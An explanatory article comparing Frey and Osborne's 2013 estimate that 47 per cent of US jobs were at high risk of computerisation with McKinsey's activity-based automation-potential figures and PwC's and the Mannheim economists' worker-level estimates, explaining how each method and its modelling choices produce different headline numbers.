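# McKinsey's and PwC's automation estimates compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

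## What did Frey and Osborne estimate, and what did it leave open?

The best-known estimate of how much human work machines could take over comes from Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine learning specialist at the University of Oxford. *The Future of Employment* (2013) put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of computerisation, their word for automation by computer-controlled equipment. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, found that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities but under 5 per cent of occupations in full. The same year, the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated in *Will robots steal our jobs?* that up to 30 per cent of UK jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s.

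These estimates measure different things. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent counts every job in any occupation that a statistical model rated as probably fully automatable. McKinsey's half is a share of work activities, so it can include hours from jobs that would still need a worker, while its 5 per cent covers only occupations in which machines could do everything. PwC estimated the risk for each worker separately. The estimates also cover different countries, so the PwC figure to compare with 47 per cent is its 38 per cent for the United States. McKinsey has since raised its estimate to 57 per cent of US work hours, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). All of these figures describe what technology could do, not how many jobs will be lost on balance.

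An occupation is a type of work in an official classification, such as "cashier". A job is one worker's post, so two cashiers in different shops hold two jobs, which may involve different work. A task is a single piece of that work, such as scanning goods or dealing with a complaint.

### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne argued that, given enough data, machines could learn almost any task, not only routine ones that follow explicit rules. Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace only routine tasks. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task, but by 2010 Google had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. The exceptions Frey and Osborne saw were tasks that ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, because robots struggled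 to identify objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones and recover after dropping something. The second was creative intelligence, because nobody could state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to program it. The third was social intelligence, which covers negotiating, persuading and caring, because software could not read emotions as they happened and lacked the common sense that people leave unspoken.

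Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes almost 1,000 occupations, to find out which occupations depend on these abilities. It contains a written list of tasks for each occupation and scores for every occupation on a standard set of features, such as manual dexterity. They merged some occupations to match official employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97 per cent of US employment.

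Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task lists for 70 of the occupations in their study and labelled each occupation 1 or 0. A 1 meant that, given plentiful data, every task could be specified well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to perform it. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, and the paper's appendix lists 37 ones and 33 zeros. Cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, clergy, plumbers and economists got a 0. The test is strict as written, but some of an accountant's tasks may not have passed it in 2013.

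The labels covered a tenth of the list. For the rest, Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which treats each occupation as a point whose nine coordinates are its scores on the O*NET features that correspond to the bottlenecks. The model assumes that a hidden "automatability" score, *f*, varies smoothly from point to point, so occupations with similar profiles get similar scores, and a labelled occupation influences near neighbours more than distant ones. A standard formula, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), turns the score into a probability, so an *f* of 0 gives 0.5 and an *f* of 3 gives about 0.95. If an occupation is unlike any in the labelled set, its probability moves towards 0.5, which indicates uncertainty. The model can also let a feature matter only when some other feature is high, which a simple linear model cannot do because it adds up the features with fixed weights.

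The figures below, from the 2013 paper, are the average levels of each feature in low-, medium- and high-risk occupations.

| Bottleneck | O*NET feature | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
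| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

The dexterity rows show that, perhaps unexpectedly, high-risk occupations require more manual dexterity than low-risk ones. On average, then, creative and social features, rather than dexterity, separate low-risk from high-risk occupations. Cramped working conditions are most common in the medium-risk group, which includes most installation and repair work.

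Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and comparing its predictions for the other half with their labels. They did this 100 times with different random halves. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model's average AUC was 0.894, compared with 0.827 for the linear alternative.

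That result shows that nine features can reproduce the experts' opinions well, but not that the experts were right. Frey and Osborne accepted that nobody could settle that question until automation had actually happened, and they treated the labels as noisy readings of the truth. The check was also easier than it looks, since the experts had labelled only the clear cases and the model was never tested on a hard one. It was partly circular too. The experts did not assess the nine features, according to *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a reanalysis by the Mannheim economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. But in their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne credit the same Oxford workshop with informing both the labels and the list of bottlenecks, so a shared belief about what machines cannot do would influence both and appear as agreement.

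### Waiters

For example, the experts read the task list for waiters and waitresses and labelled the occupation 0, meaning not automatable. The classifier, using the occupation's nine scores and all 70 labels, including that 0, gave it a probability of 0.94, which ranked it 592nd of 702 occupations from least to most automatable. Its scores evidently resembled those of occupations labelled 1 closely enough to outweigh its own label. Similar jobs received similar probabilities: 0.91 for dining-room attendants, 0.96 for counter attendants and 0.97 for restaurant hosts.

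Frey and Osborne saw this as the method correcting a mistake. In *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), they said that events had proved the algorithm right, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had opened. One chain is weak evidence, because it shows only that some restaurants can operate without waiters, not that machines can do what waiters do in the others. None of the nine features records whether customers prefer to be served by a person.

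Seven of the 37 occupations that the experts had called fully automatable scored below the high-risk threshold, including surveyors (0.38), transit and intercity bus drivers (0.67) and delivery drivers (0.69). Only two of the 33 they had called not automatable scored above it: waiters, and hunters and trappers.

### From probabilities to 47 per cent

Finally, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation reached 0.7 and low risk if it fell below 0.3, then added up the people employed in each group in 2010. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 per cent of US employment, medium-risk ones for 19 per cent and low-risk ones for 33 per cent (the figures do not sum to 100 because of rounding). Most transport, office and factory work was high risk, as was a large share of service, sales and construction work. Management, teaching, health care and the arts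 were mostly low risk. Probabilities could differ widely within a single field. In law, for example, paralegals scored 0.94 and lawyers 0.035. Wages and education both fell as the probability rose.

Waiters' score of 0.94 is the estimated probability that the whole occupation is automatable, not the share of a waiter's tasks that machines could do or the share of waiters they could replace. The 47 per cent includes every job in occupations that scored above 0.7. It therefore excludes all maids and housekeeping cleaners, whose occupation scored 0.69.

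Employment was concentrated near the two ends of the probability scale, 0 and 1. The middle band held the fewest jobs, although it was the widest of the three. Frey and Osborne attributed the two peaks to the model's confidence about most occupations. The study's design probably contributed too. The experts could answer only yes or no, and they answered only where they felt sure, so the training data included no example of a half-automatable occupation. A cut-off at 0.7 captures nearly all the jobs in the upper peak. A method that moved those jobs towards the middle would report far fewer at high risk, even if its average probability were much the same.

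### What the paper left out

Frey and Osborne acknowledged most of the gaps in their estimate. They said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They did not model the cost of machines or labour, which determines whether a firm buys a machine, though they expected wages to rise relative to the price of capital in the long run, making automation more attractive. They also set aside regulation and public resistance, while noting that California and Nevada were then changing their laws to allow driverless cars. Finally, they considered only which occupations in the 2010 mix machines could take over, and left out any work that higher productivity or new industries might create.

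The paper is less consistent on timing. It gives the period as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and in 2018 Osborne and Frey insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction". Yet in 2013 they also wrote that readers can treat the probability scale as a rough timeline, with high-probability occupations likely to be automated relatively soon. PwC understandably took the estimate to refer to the early 2030s.

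The omission that drew the most attention was variation within occupations. The paper's caveat is fairly narrow. It says that because the probabilities describe full automation, they miss cases where a machine takes over some tasks and the worker moves on to others. Five years later, Frey and Osborne quoted the first half of that caveat and took it more broadly to mean that workers in the same occupation may do somewhat different things. They thought this made little difference, since a taxi driver's or a cashier's job is much the same everywhere.

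Arntz and colleagues criticised what they called the "occupation-based approach", which applies Frey and Osborne's scores to other countries by assuming that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. Every job in an occupation gets the same probability, and countries differ only in how many people work in each occupation. Other researchers had used this approach to put about 35 per cent of jobs at risk in Finland and 59 per cent in Germany, and PwC gives about 35 per cent for the UK on the same basis. Arntz and colleagues objected that machines usually replace tasks rather than occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but in a US survey only 24 per cent of them could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability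 was 0.92 and the share was 4 per cent.

These percentages show that many jobs in the high-risk group involved work that Frey and Osborne considered hard to automate in their 2013 paper, and that one score per occupation could not distinguish the more exposed workers from the less exposed. They do not prove the scores wrong. A shop assistant who talks to customers all day may still lose the job if customers start buying another way, and the survey question does not distinguish a chat at the till from a difficult negotiation.

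O*NET could not settle the point because it has only one profile per occupation. The alternative was PIAAC, the Survey of Adult Skills run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *The background questionnaire of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, interviewers ask individual workers which tasks they perform and how often, from "never" to "every day". The questions cover reading, calculating, using computers, persuading people, working with colleagues and physical labour, among other things. Researchers can then take a task-based approach, giving each worker a separate probability based on the tasks that worker reports. But interviewers do not ask how important each task is to the job, and the data that Arntz and colleagues used sorted workers into much broader occupational groups than O*NET does, which made it hard to match a worker to one of the 702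 scores. They estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk, starting from the same scores that had produced Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent.

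## How did McKinsey find half of work activities automatable but under 5% of occupations?

Arntz and colleagues avoided a single score per occupation by looking at individual workers, whereas McKinsey kept the occupations but divided each into work activities. In *A Future That Works*, published by the McKinsey Global Institute in January 2017, James Manyika, Michael Chui and colleagues estimated technical automation potential, which is the share of working time spent on activities that employers could automate by adapting demonstrated technology. Technology counts as demonstrated if it works in a laboratory, even if nobody sells it yet. McKinsey later issued an updated edition with some different totals, but the 2017 figures below come from the January edition.

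### From 800 occupations to 2,000 activities

Like Frey and Osborne, McKinsey started from O*NET. It split about 800 occupations into more than 2,000 work activities, many of which occur in several occupations. A retail salesperson, for example, greets customers, answers questions about products, demonstrates their features, cleans the work area and processes sales.

McKinsey then scored each activity on how much it requires each of 18 capabilities, such as recognising patterns, retrieving information, understanding natural language, sensing other people's emotions and handling small objects. The scores ran from 0 (not needed) to 3 (needed at a high human level), and there were more than 36,000 of them. An algorithm produced some of them by matching keywords to the titles of the activities, and researchers corrected the results by hand. McKinsey also rated existing technology on the same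 18 capabilities.

An activity counts as automatable if technology has reached at least the level that the activity requires in all 18 capabilities. An occupation's automation potential is the share of its working time spent on automatable activities.

Suppose a shop assistant spends 30 per cent of the day processing sales, 30 per cent answering questions, 15 per cent cleaning, 15 per cent demonstrating products and 10 per cent greeting people. (These shares are invented.) If technology can process sales and clean but cannot do the other three activities well enough, the occupation's automation potential is 45 per cent of working time. Frey and Osborne's 0.92 for retail salespeople is instead an estimated probability that the occupation as a whole can be automated.

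McKinsey added up the hours across the US economy and estimated that 46 per cent of working time could be automated. It also broke this figure down by type of activity.

| Type of activity | Share of US working time (%) | Automatable part of that time (%) | Contribution to the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable physical work | 18 | 81 | 14.6 |
| Processing data | 16 | 69 | 11.0 |
| Collecting data | 17 | 64 | 10.9 |
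| Unpredictable physical work | 12 | 26 | 3.1 |
| Dealing with customers and other outsiders | 16 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Applying expertise | 14 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Managing people | 7 | 9 | 0.6 |

The activities in the first three rows take up about half of American working time and account for four-fifths of the automatable hours. Packing boxes on a production line is predictable physical work, while repairing a roof is unpredictable. McKinsey found that about half of work activities worldwide could be automated. That figure is less reliable than the American one because O*NET describes American work, and a shop assistant in Lagos may divide the day quite differently from one in Ohio.

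The scoring is the weakest part of the method. An activity title is only a few words long, and a keyword match can pick up only what those words mention. Greeting customers also gets the same set of requirements in a discount store as at a jeweller's. Arntz and colleagues objected that the occupation-based approach ignores differences between jobs within an occupation, and McKinsey's scoring similarly ignores differences within an activity.

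McKinsey did not publish its ratings of the activities, so outsiders cannot check them or trace an occupation's figure to the activity or capability that produced it. Frey and Osborne did publish all their labels and probabilities.

If the algorithm set the required capability levels too high for some activities and too low for others, the errors would partly cancel across 2,000 activities, so the 46 per cent is probably more reliable than the figure for any one occupation. Errors in McKinsey's ratings of the technology would not cancel. If it rated machines one level too high at handling objects, for example, every activity that depended on that level would be wrongly counted as automatable.

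### Half of the hours, but hardly any whole occupations

The 5 per cent figure comes from the same scores, but it counts only occupations in which every activity could be automated. Automatable hours in all other occupations still count towards the estimate that half of work activities could be automated. The shop assistant above adds 45 per cent of a working day to that estimate but is not counted in the 5 per cent.

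Half of all activities can be automatable even when very few occupations are fully automatable. For example, if every occupation had five activities, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being automatable, then on average half of the activities would be automatable, but all five would be in only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of occupations. With ten activities per occupation, the share would fall to about one in a thousand.

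In practice, the activities within an occupation are not independent. Someone who processes data for part of the day probably spends much of the rest collecting it, and both activities score high for automation, so fully automatable occupations should be more common than the calculation implies. In the extreme case, where either all or none of an occupation's activities are automatable, half of all occupations would be fully automatable, and the average potential would still be a half. The number of occupations machines could take over completely therefore can't be worked out from the average alone. It depends on whether automatable work is concentrated in certain occupations or spread across nearly all of them, and McKinsey found it widely spread. Frey and Osborne in effect assumed the extreme case by giving occupations yes-or-no labels.

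### What happens when the cut-off moves

McKinsey published the distribution behind its second headline, covering 820 occupation titles.

| Automatable share of working time | Occupation titles that reach it (%) |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1 |
| More than 70% | 26 |
| More than 50% | 42 |
| More than 30% | 62 |

"Under 5 per cent" is therefore a loose description of the table's figure, which is 1 per cent. The table would also support other headlines. A newspaper could report that machines can do most of the work in 42 per cent of occupations, which would sound close to Frey and Osborne's estimate, or that only 1 per cent of occupations are fully automatable, which would seem to contradict it. McKinsey's own December 2017 summary, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages*, pairs the under-5-per-cent figure with the finding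 that at least a third of activities could be automated in about 60 per cent of occupations.

The 26 per cent in the second row is not directly comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, although both use a cut-off of 70. McKinsey's figure is a share of occupations, so an occupation with millions of workers counts the same as one with a few thousand, whereas the 47 per cent is a share of employment. McKinsey's cut-off is also 70 per cent of hours, which leaves people with the other 30 per cent of the work, while Frey and Osborne's is a 70 per cent probability that machines could do all of it.

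McKinsey's figure of 1 per cent for whole occupations is also a poor guide to how many workers an employer could do without, because an occupation can lose many jobs without being fully automated. If machines took over 70 per cent of the hours in an occupation and demand for its output stayed the same, three people could in principle do the work of ten. In practice, demand may grow as costs fall, and the remaining hours cannot always be combined into fewer jobs. For example, a small shop that needs somebody present to greet customers still has to employ that person when machines do most of the other work.

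### From potential to adoption

The potential figures describe what machines could do now if cost and delay did not matter. To estimate when employers might really use them, McKinsey built a separate model with four stages:

- Technical feasibility: the date at which technology reaches the level that an activity requires on every capability.
- Solution development: the time that engineers then need to turn those capabilities into a product for that particular activity.
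- Economic feasibility: the point at which the product costs less than the wages of the people doing the work. An identical machine can pay for itself years earlier in a high-wage country.
- Diffusion: the spread of the product from the first firms that buy it to the rest.

For the last stage McKinsey used a Bass diffusion curve, a standard model of how new products spread. If *F* is the share of eventual users who have adopted, the curve follows d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*). The constant *p* reflects adoption by firms acting independently, and *q* reflects adoption by firms copying others. Adoption starts slowly because there are few firms to copy, speeds up, and then slows as fewer non-users remain. With illustrative values (not McKinsey's) of *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4 a year, half of the users have adopted after about nine years and 90 per cent after about fourteen.

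Combining the four stages, McKinsey estimated that half of today's work activities would be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years. The range from 2035 to 2075 comes from running the model with faster and slower assumptions, so it is not a statistical margin of error and has no probability attached. The potential figure implies little about timing, since the same study found that half of the world's working time was automatable in 2017 but might still not be automated in 2070.

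McKinsey also estimated how much automation could add to productivity growth, assuming that displaced workers find other work and are as productive there as they were before. Its estimates of automation potential and adoption do not depend on that assumption, but its estimate of the economic gains does. The gains are smaller if displaced workers stay unemployed or end up in less productive work, and most readers of an automation study want to know whether that will happen.

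*Jobs lost, jobs gained*, which McKinsey published in December 2017, addressed this question. It kept the same method for measuring automation potential and compared the jobs that automation might remove by 2030 with those that other trends might create. According to McKinsey's summary, reposted by the German website Sonnenseite, there may be enough work to maintain full employment to 2030 under most scenarios. This conclusion is better supported than an assumption but less certain than a forecast, since each scenario depends on guesses about how fast automation spreads and how much new demand for labour appears. Even if there were enough work overall, a displaced shop assistant might not be able to do it or want to live where it was.

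### Revisions since 2017

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, led McKinsey to raise its estimate of technical potential in June 2023. It estimated that current technology could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 per cent of employees' time, up from half (Business Today, 2023). McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* attributes the rise largely to machines' better understanding of natural language, which is required for activities that account for 25 per cent of working time.

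The pass-or-fail test explains how one capability could move the total so far. Many activities had presumably failed in 2017 on language alone, and all of them passed together once technology reached the required level. In the invented example above, the shop assistant's potential would jump from 45 to 75 per cent as soon as a machine could answer customers' questions, with no other change to the job or the machine. For the same reason, the estimate would have risen little while language technology improved steadily below the threshold, and then a great deal at once when it reached it.

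McKinsey also brought its adoption dates forward. In the new scenarios, half of today's work activities are automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, which McKinsey describes as about a decade earlier than in 2017. The early scenario moved forward by only five years, from 2035, and the late one by fifteen, from 2075. Generative AI did more to rule out very slow automation than to make very fast automation possible, presumably because product development, costs and diffusion slow adoption however good the technology is.

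In McKinsey's November 2025 report, *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues estimate that technology could cover 57 per cent of US work hours, with agents covering 44 per cent and robots 13 per cent. They use "agents" for any technology that does non-physical work and "robots" for any that does physical work. The basic procedure is still the one from 2017, with about 800 occupations, about 2,000 activities and a comparison of capabilities.

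The estimated automation potential of 57 per cent is below the 60 to 70 per cent estimated in 2023, but it covers only the United States and is the lower of two estimates. Experts disagreed about what technology can already do, so Yee and colleagues calculated a cautious "late" scenario and a more optimistic "early" one, and used the late one for their headline figure. The early scenario gives 65 per cent for the United States and 60 to 70 per cent worldwide, the same range as in 2023.

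| Year of estimate | Working time covered | Technical automation potential |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | United States | 46% |
| 2017 | World | About 50% |
| 2023 | World | 60–70% |
| 2025, late scenario | United States | 57% |
| 2025, early scenario | United States | 65% |
| 2025, early scenario | World | 60–70% |

The fairest comparison over the whole period is between the American figures, which rose from 46 per cent in 2017 to 57 to 65 per cent in 2025. The increase is 11 points at the lower end of the 2025 range. Oddly, the contribution from physical work fell by about 5 points, from about 18 for the two kinds of physical work in the 2017 breakdown to 13 in 2025, while the contribution from all other work rose by about 16 points, from about 28 to 44.

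The gain fits the explanation McKinsey gave in 2023 and is probably a real change in technology. Robots have not become worse at packing boxes since 2017, so the loss must come from some mixture of stricter ratings, the choice of the late scenario, a different line between physical and other work, and changes in the jobs Americans do. The 5 points are approximate because the categories do not match exactly. But if changes of method can lower one part of the estimate by about that much, they could also have raised or lowered the other part, so the whole 11 points may not all reflect technical progress.

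Yee and colleagues also returned to whole occupations. They sorted the roughly 800 occupations into seven groups according to how much of the work people, agents and robots could each do, then counted the workers in each group, which avoids the problem of unweighted titles. About 40 per cent of US jobs are in occupations where agents, robots or both could do most of the work, and 34 per cent are in occupations that would remain mostly human, such as nursing. The 40 per cent is close to Frey and Osborne's 47, but the occupations differ. Frey and Osborne rated lawyers low risk, whereas Yee and colleagues place them with accountants and software developers among the occupations whose work agents could mostly do. McKinsey expects people to go on guiding and checking much of this work, so jobs in the 40 per cent could change a great deal without necessarily disappearing.

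The 2025 report is more guarded than the 2017 one about what happens to displaced workers. Yee and colleagues say that whether new jobs will absorb them is beyond the scope of their research. They estimate that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030, which they calculate by multiplying employment, wages and the share of work automated in their midpoint adoption scenario. That figure is the wage value of the hours that machines would free. How much of it becomes extra output depends on what people do with those hours.

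## How did PwC get 30% of UK jobs from data that had given 10%?

McKinsey made its own assessment of what machines can do, whereas PwC took Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities as given. PwC linked them to the workers in PIAAC, as Arntz and colleagues had done a year earlier. From the same data, Arntz and colleagues put 10 per cent of UK jobs at high risk and PwC put 30 per cent. The gap comes from the statistical step that converts the probability for an occupation into one for an individual worker.

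### The Mannheim study

Arntz and colleagues, whose paper is often called the Mannheim study, first had to give each American worker in PIAAC a probability. Because PIAAC's occupational groups are so broad, several of Frey and Osborne's scores could apply to the same person. Arntz and colleagues therefore made a copy of the worker for each possible score and gave the copies equal weights adding up to one. They then repeated two steps:

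1. Fit a fractional logit, which is a regression for outcomes between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of a worker's characteristics by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the same S-shaped formula that Frey and Osborne used. The coefficients are the ones that best match the scores attached to the copies.
2. Compare each worker's predicted probability with that worker's possible scores, and shift weight towards the copies whose scores are closest to it.

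The new weights change the coefficients, the coefficients change the predictions, and the predictions change the weights again, until the weights settle. In an invented example, a clerk might belong to an occupation scored 0.98 or to one scored 0.40, and the regression predicts 0.50 for someone with that clerk's tasks. The 0.40 copy of the clerk gains weight and the 0.98 copy loses it. The clerk's final result is the regression's prediction rather than either original score.

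About 25 of the inputs were tasks, such as selling, persuading people and filling in forms. Arntz and colleagues converted workers' answers about how often they did each task into shares of working time, so filling in forms for five minutes a day counts as much as selling for six hours a day. The other inputs included sex, age, education, income, test scores, and the size and sector of the employer.

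Arntz and colleagues fitted the model to American workers and applied it to 20 other countries, assuming that the same tasks are equally automatable everywhere. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. The average probability of automation was much higher, at 38 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in the UK. Most workers were in the middle of the scale, and few passed the 70 per cent cut-off for high risk.

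### Why PwC called the low figure an artefact

PwC reproduced the Mannheim results for the United States, then reran the procedure with three different sets of predictors. As the predictors improved, the predictions spread out from the middle towards the two peaks in Frey and Osborne's scores, and more jobs passed the cut-off for high risk. PwC concluded that the Mannheim study had found few high-risk jobs because its model predicted the scores poorly.

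There is a general reason to expect this. A regression's predictions vary less than the outcomes it is fitted to. In an ordinary linear regression,

Var(predictions) = *R*² × Var(outcomes),

where *R*² is the share of the variation that the predictors explain. A fractional logit does not follow this formula exactly, but it behaves similarly.

Suppose half of workers have a score of 0.95 and half 0.05, so that 50 per cent are above the high-risk threshold of 0.7. If the predictors explain a quarter of the variation in scores and the predictions form a bell curve, only about 19 per cent of workers will have a prediction above 0.7. If the predictors explain a tenth, about 8 per cent will. If they explain none, every worker gets the average of 0.5 and nobody is counted as high risk, although the jobs are the same in every case.

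PwC therefore kept the reweighting procedure only for matching occupation codes, to decide which of Frey and Osborne's scores best suited each worker. It then trained a new classifier on the matched data, using the characteristics of workers as well as their tasks, adjusted it to the original American sample and applied it to other countries. PwC estimated that 30 per cent of jobs were at high risk in the UK, 38 per cent in the United States, 35 per cent in Germany and 21 per cent in Japan. It did not specify the type of classifier, list the predictors in its three sets or publish the performance figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

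### Does PwC's estimate support the 47 per cent?

PwC is right to criticise the Mannheim study's weak predictors, which push the high-risk share down. But a model that predicted Frey and Osborne's scores perfectly would produce roughly their total, so a better classifier will tend to move towards 47 per cent whether or not the original experts were right about what machines can do. If they were wrong about accountants, for example, it will reproduce that mistake more closely. PwC's agreement with Frey and Osborne is therefore not independent confirmation of their estimate.

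The model that best fits occupation scores also may not be the best model of individual jobs. All bookkeepers get the same score, so a model that gives two of them different probabilities because they do different work will fit that score less well, even if it describes their jobs better.

In a later journal article, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), the Mannheim economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage estimated that accounting for differences in tasks within occupations cuts the share of US jobs at risk from 38 to 9 per cent, other things being equal. PwC's estimate for the United States was also 38 per cent. That may be a coincidence, but it may also mean that PwC's classifier made almost no allowance for differences between workers in the same occupation.

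Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, separated the effect of these differences from the effect of how researchers code the experts' opinions. They asked 35 machine-learning and industry experts whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of common Austrian occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years, a looser test than Frey and Osborne's. They then linked the answers to PIAAC and used several methods to estimate the share of Austrian jobs at high risk.

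| What the model was fitted to | Tasks measured for | Jobs at high risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, where at least 90% of experts agreed | Each worker | 57 |
| Yes-or-no labels, where at least 75% agreed | Each worker | 45 |
| Yes-or-no labels, where at least 50% agreed | Each worker | 24 |
| Average expert opinion | Each occupation | 20 |
| Average expert opinion | Each worker | 12 |

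Measuring tasks for each worker instead of each occupation lowered the share from 20 to 12 per cent. Replacing the 75 per cent labels with average opinions lowered it much more, from 45 to 12 per cent. Both models in the second comparison used tasks reported by individual workers and the same formula, but the one with yes-or-no labels left out the occupations on which experts disagreed, as Frey and Osborne had done when they labelled only the clear cases.

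Lorenz and colleagues find the lower shares more plausible, partly because the model of average opinions predicted unseen data better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with slightly above 0.6 for the other model. But the two models predicted different things, so the comparison is not decisive. An average opinion of 0.5 also means that the experts were split, not that machines could do half the work. The results from Lorenz and colleagues still support PwC's suspicion that modelling choices produced much of the Mannheim study's low figure, but they also show that similar choices can produce a high one.

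Independent evidence would have to start from different judgements about what machines can do. Lorenz and colleagues cite a German study by Dengler and Matthes, which classified tasks as routine or non-routine. It put 15 per cent of workers at high risk, close to the Mannheim study's 12 per cent for Germany. But Frey and Osborne's main argument was that automation is no longer limited to routine work, so they would expect this method to underestimate the risk.

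### Education as an input and a finding

PwC found that, among workers' characteristics, education mattered most to their risk of automation. It rated 46 per cent of UK workers with no more than GCSEs (exams taken at about 16) as at high risk, compared with 12 per cent of graduates. Education also explained much of the difference between industries. PwC rated 44 per cent of jobs in wholesale and retail as high risk, compared with 17 per cent in health and social work, although it found that people in the two sectors did broadly similar mixes of tasks. In health and social work, 44 per cent of jobs required a high level of education, compared with 14 per cent in wholesale and retail.

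However, education was one of the classifier's inputs, and the scores it was trained on were already lower in occupations that employ more graduates. The finding therefore partly repeats a pattern in Frey and Osborne's results. It could still be informative if education is a proxy for aspects of work that the survey misses. A nurse and a shop assistant may both say that they advise people every day, but bad advice from the nurse can be far more dangerous. Education is a poor proxy for a graduate working on a till, whose degree lowers the job's estimated risk of automation without changing the work.

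PwC also argued that educated workers can adapt more easily to new technology. That is a good reason to expect them to find other work, but it does not make their current jobs harder to automate.

The same issue affects comparisons between countries. PwC put 61 per cent of American jobs in finance and insurance at high risk, compared with 32 per cent in the UK, and attributed the gap mainly to British finance workers being better educated. It suggested that many of them work in international markets in the City of London, while more Americans work in retail banking. That may well be true, but a survey of tasks should show such a difference directly.

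### Twenty-nine countries and three waves

PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* extended the analysis in 2018 to more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 22 per cent in Finland and South Korea to 44 per cent in Slovakia.

| Country | Mannheim study, 2016 (%) | PwC, 2017 (%) | PwC, 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 11 | – | 44 |
| United States | 9 | 38 | 38 |
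| Germany | 12 | 35 | 37 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Japan | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Finland | 7 | – | 22 |
| South Korea | 6 | – | 22 |

PwC's figures are about three to four times as high as the Mannheim study's. The order of the countries also differs, with the United States slightly below the UK in the Mannheim study and well above it in PwC's. PwC's larger sample makes its comparisons between groups of workers more precise, but it cannot correct errors in the scores, which are still based on the judgements that Frey and Osborne collected for 70 American occupations.

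PwC also divided the period to the mid-2030s into three overlapping waves. In the algorithm wave, software takes over simple calculations and the analysis of structured data, such as credit scoring. In the augmentation wave, repeatable office work, such as filling in forms, is automated, and robots work in controlled places such as warehouses. In the autonomy wave, machines do physical work and solve problems in changing surroundings, as driverless vehicles must. PwC's press release *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust to future waves* (2018) gave separate figures for women and men.

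| Wave | Date | All jobs at high risk (%) | Women's jobs (%) | Men's jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Early 2020s | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Augmentation | Late 2020s | 19 | 23 | 16 |
| Autonomy | Mid-2030s | 30 | 26 | 34 |

The figures are cumulative medians across the 29 countries, and the full report rounds the 19 per cent to about 20. Women's jobs are more exposed at first because more women do clerical work. Men's jobs become more exposed in the last wave because more men drive, build and operate machinery.

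PwC started with Frey and Osborne's labels and simulated scenarios in which different tasks and occupations were easier or harder to automate. It then spread the results over 2018 to 2037 using a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how firms, workers and consumers across an economy respond to a change. PwC did not derive these dates from any record of how quickly firms had adopted earlier machines, and it warned that they were only a broad indication.

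PwC's dates are also ambiguous. PwC described its estimates as mainly about technical feasibility, but it used an economic model to help set the timing. "By the late 2020s" could therefore mean that machines would be able to do the work by then or that firms would be using them, two questions that McKinsey treated separately.

PwC also expected automation to create jobs. In 2017 it estimated that 5 per cent or more of UK jobs in the 2030s might be new types of job related to AI and robotics, and it expected higher incomes to create many more jobs of existing types. It based the 5 per cent on an earlier study, written with Frey, which found that about 6 per cent of UK jobs in 2013 were of types that had not existed in 1990.

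### The 2018 OECD study and Frey and Osborne's reply

In 2018 the OECD published a second estimate from PIAAC, *Automation, skills use and training*, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. It covered 32 countries and avoided much of the Mannheim study's matching problem by using more detailed occupation codes. According to Lorenz and colleagues, Nedelkoska and Quintini used Canadian data to estimate how the engineering bottlenecks relate to automation risk, then applied the result to workers elsewhere. The study put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, used a similar method on a different survey, which covered EU workers, and also got about 14 per cent. The low figures are therefore not limited to PIAAC data, although Pouliakas also relied on Frey and Osborne's 70 labels.

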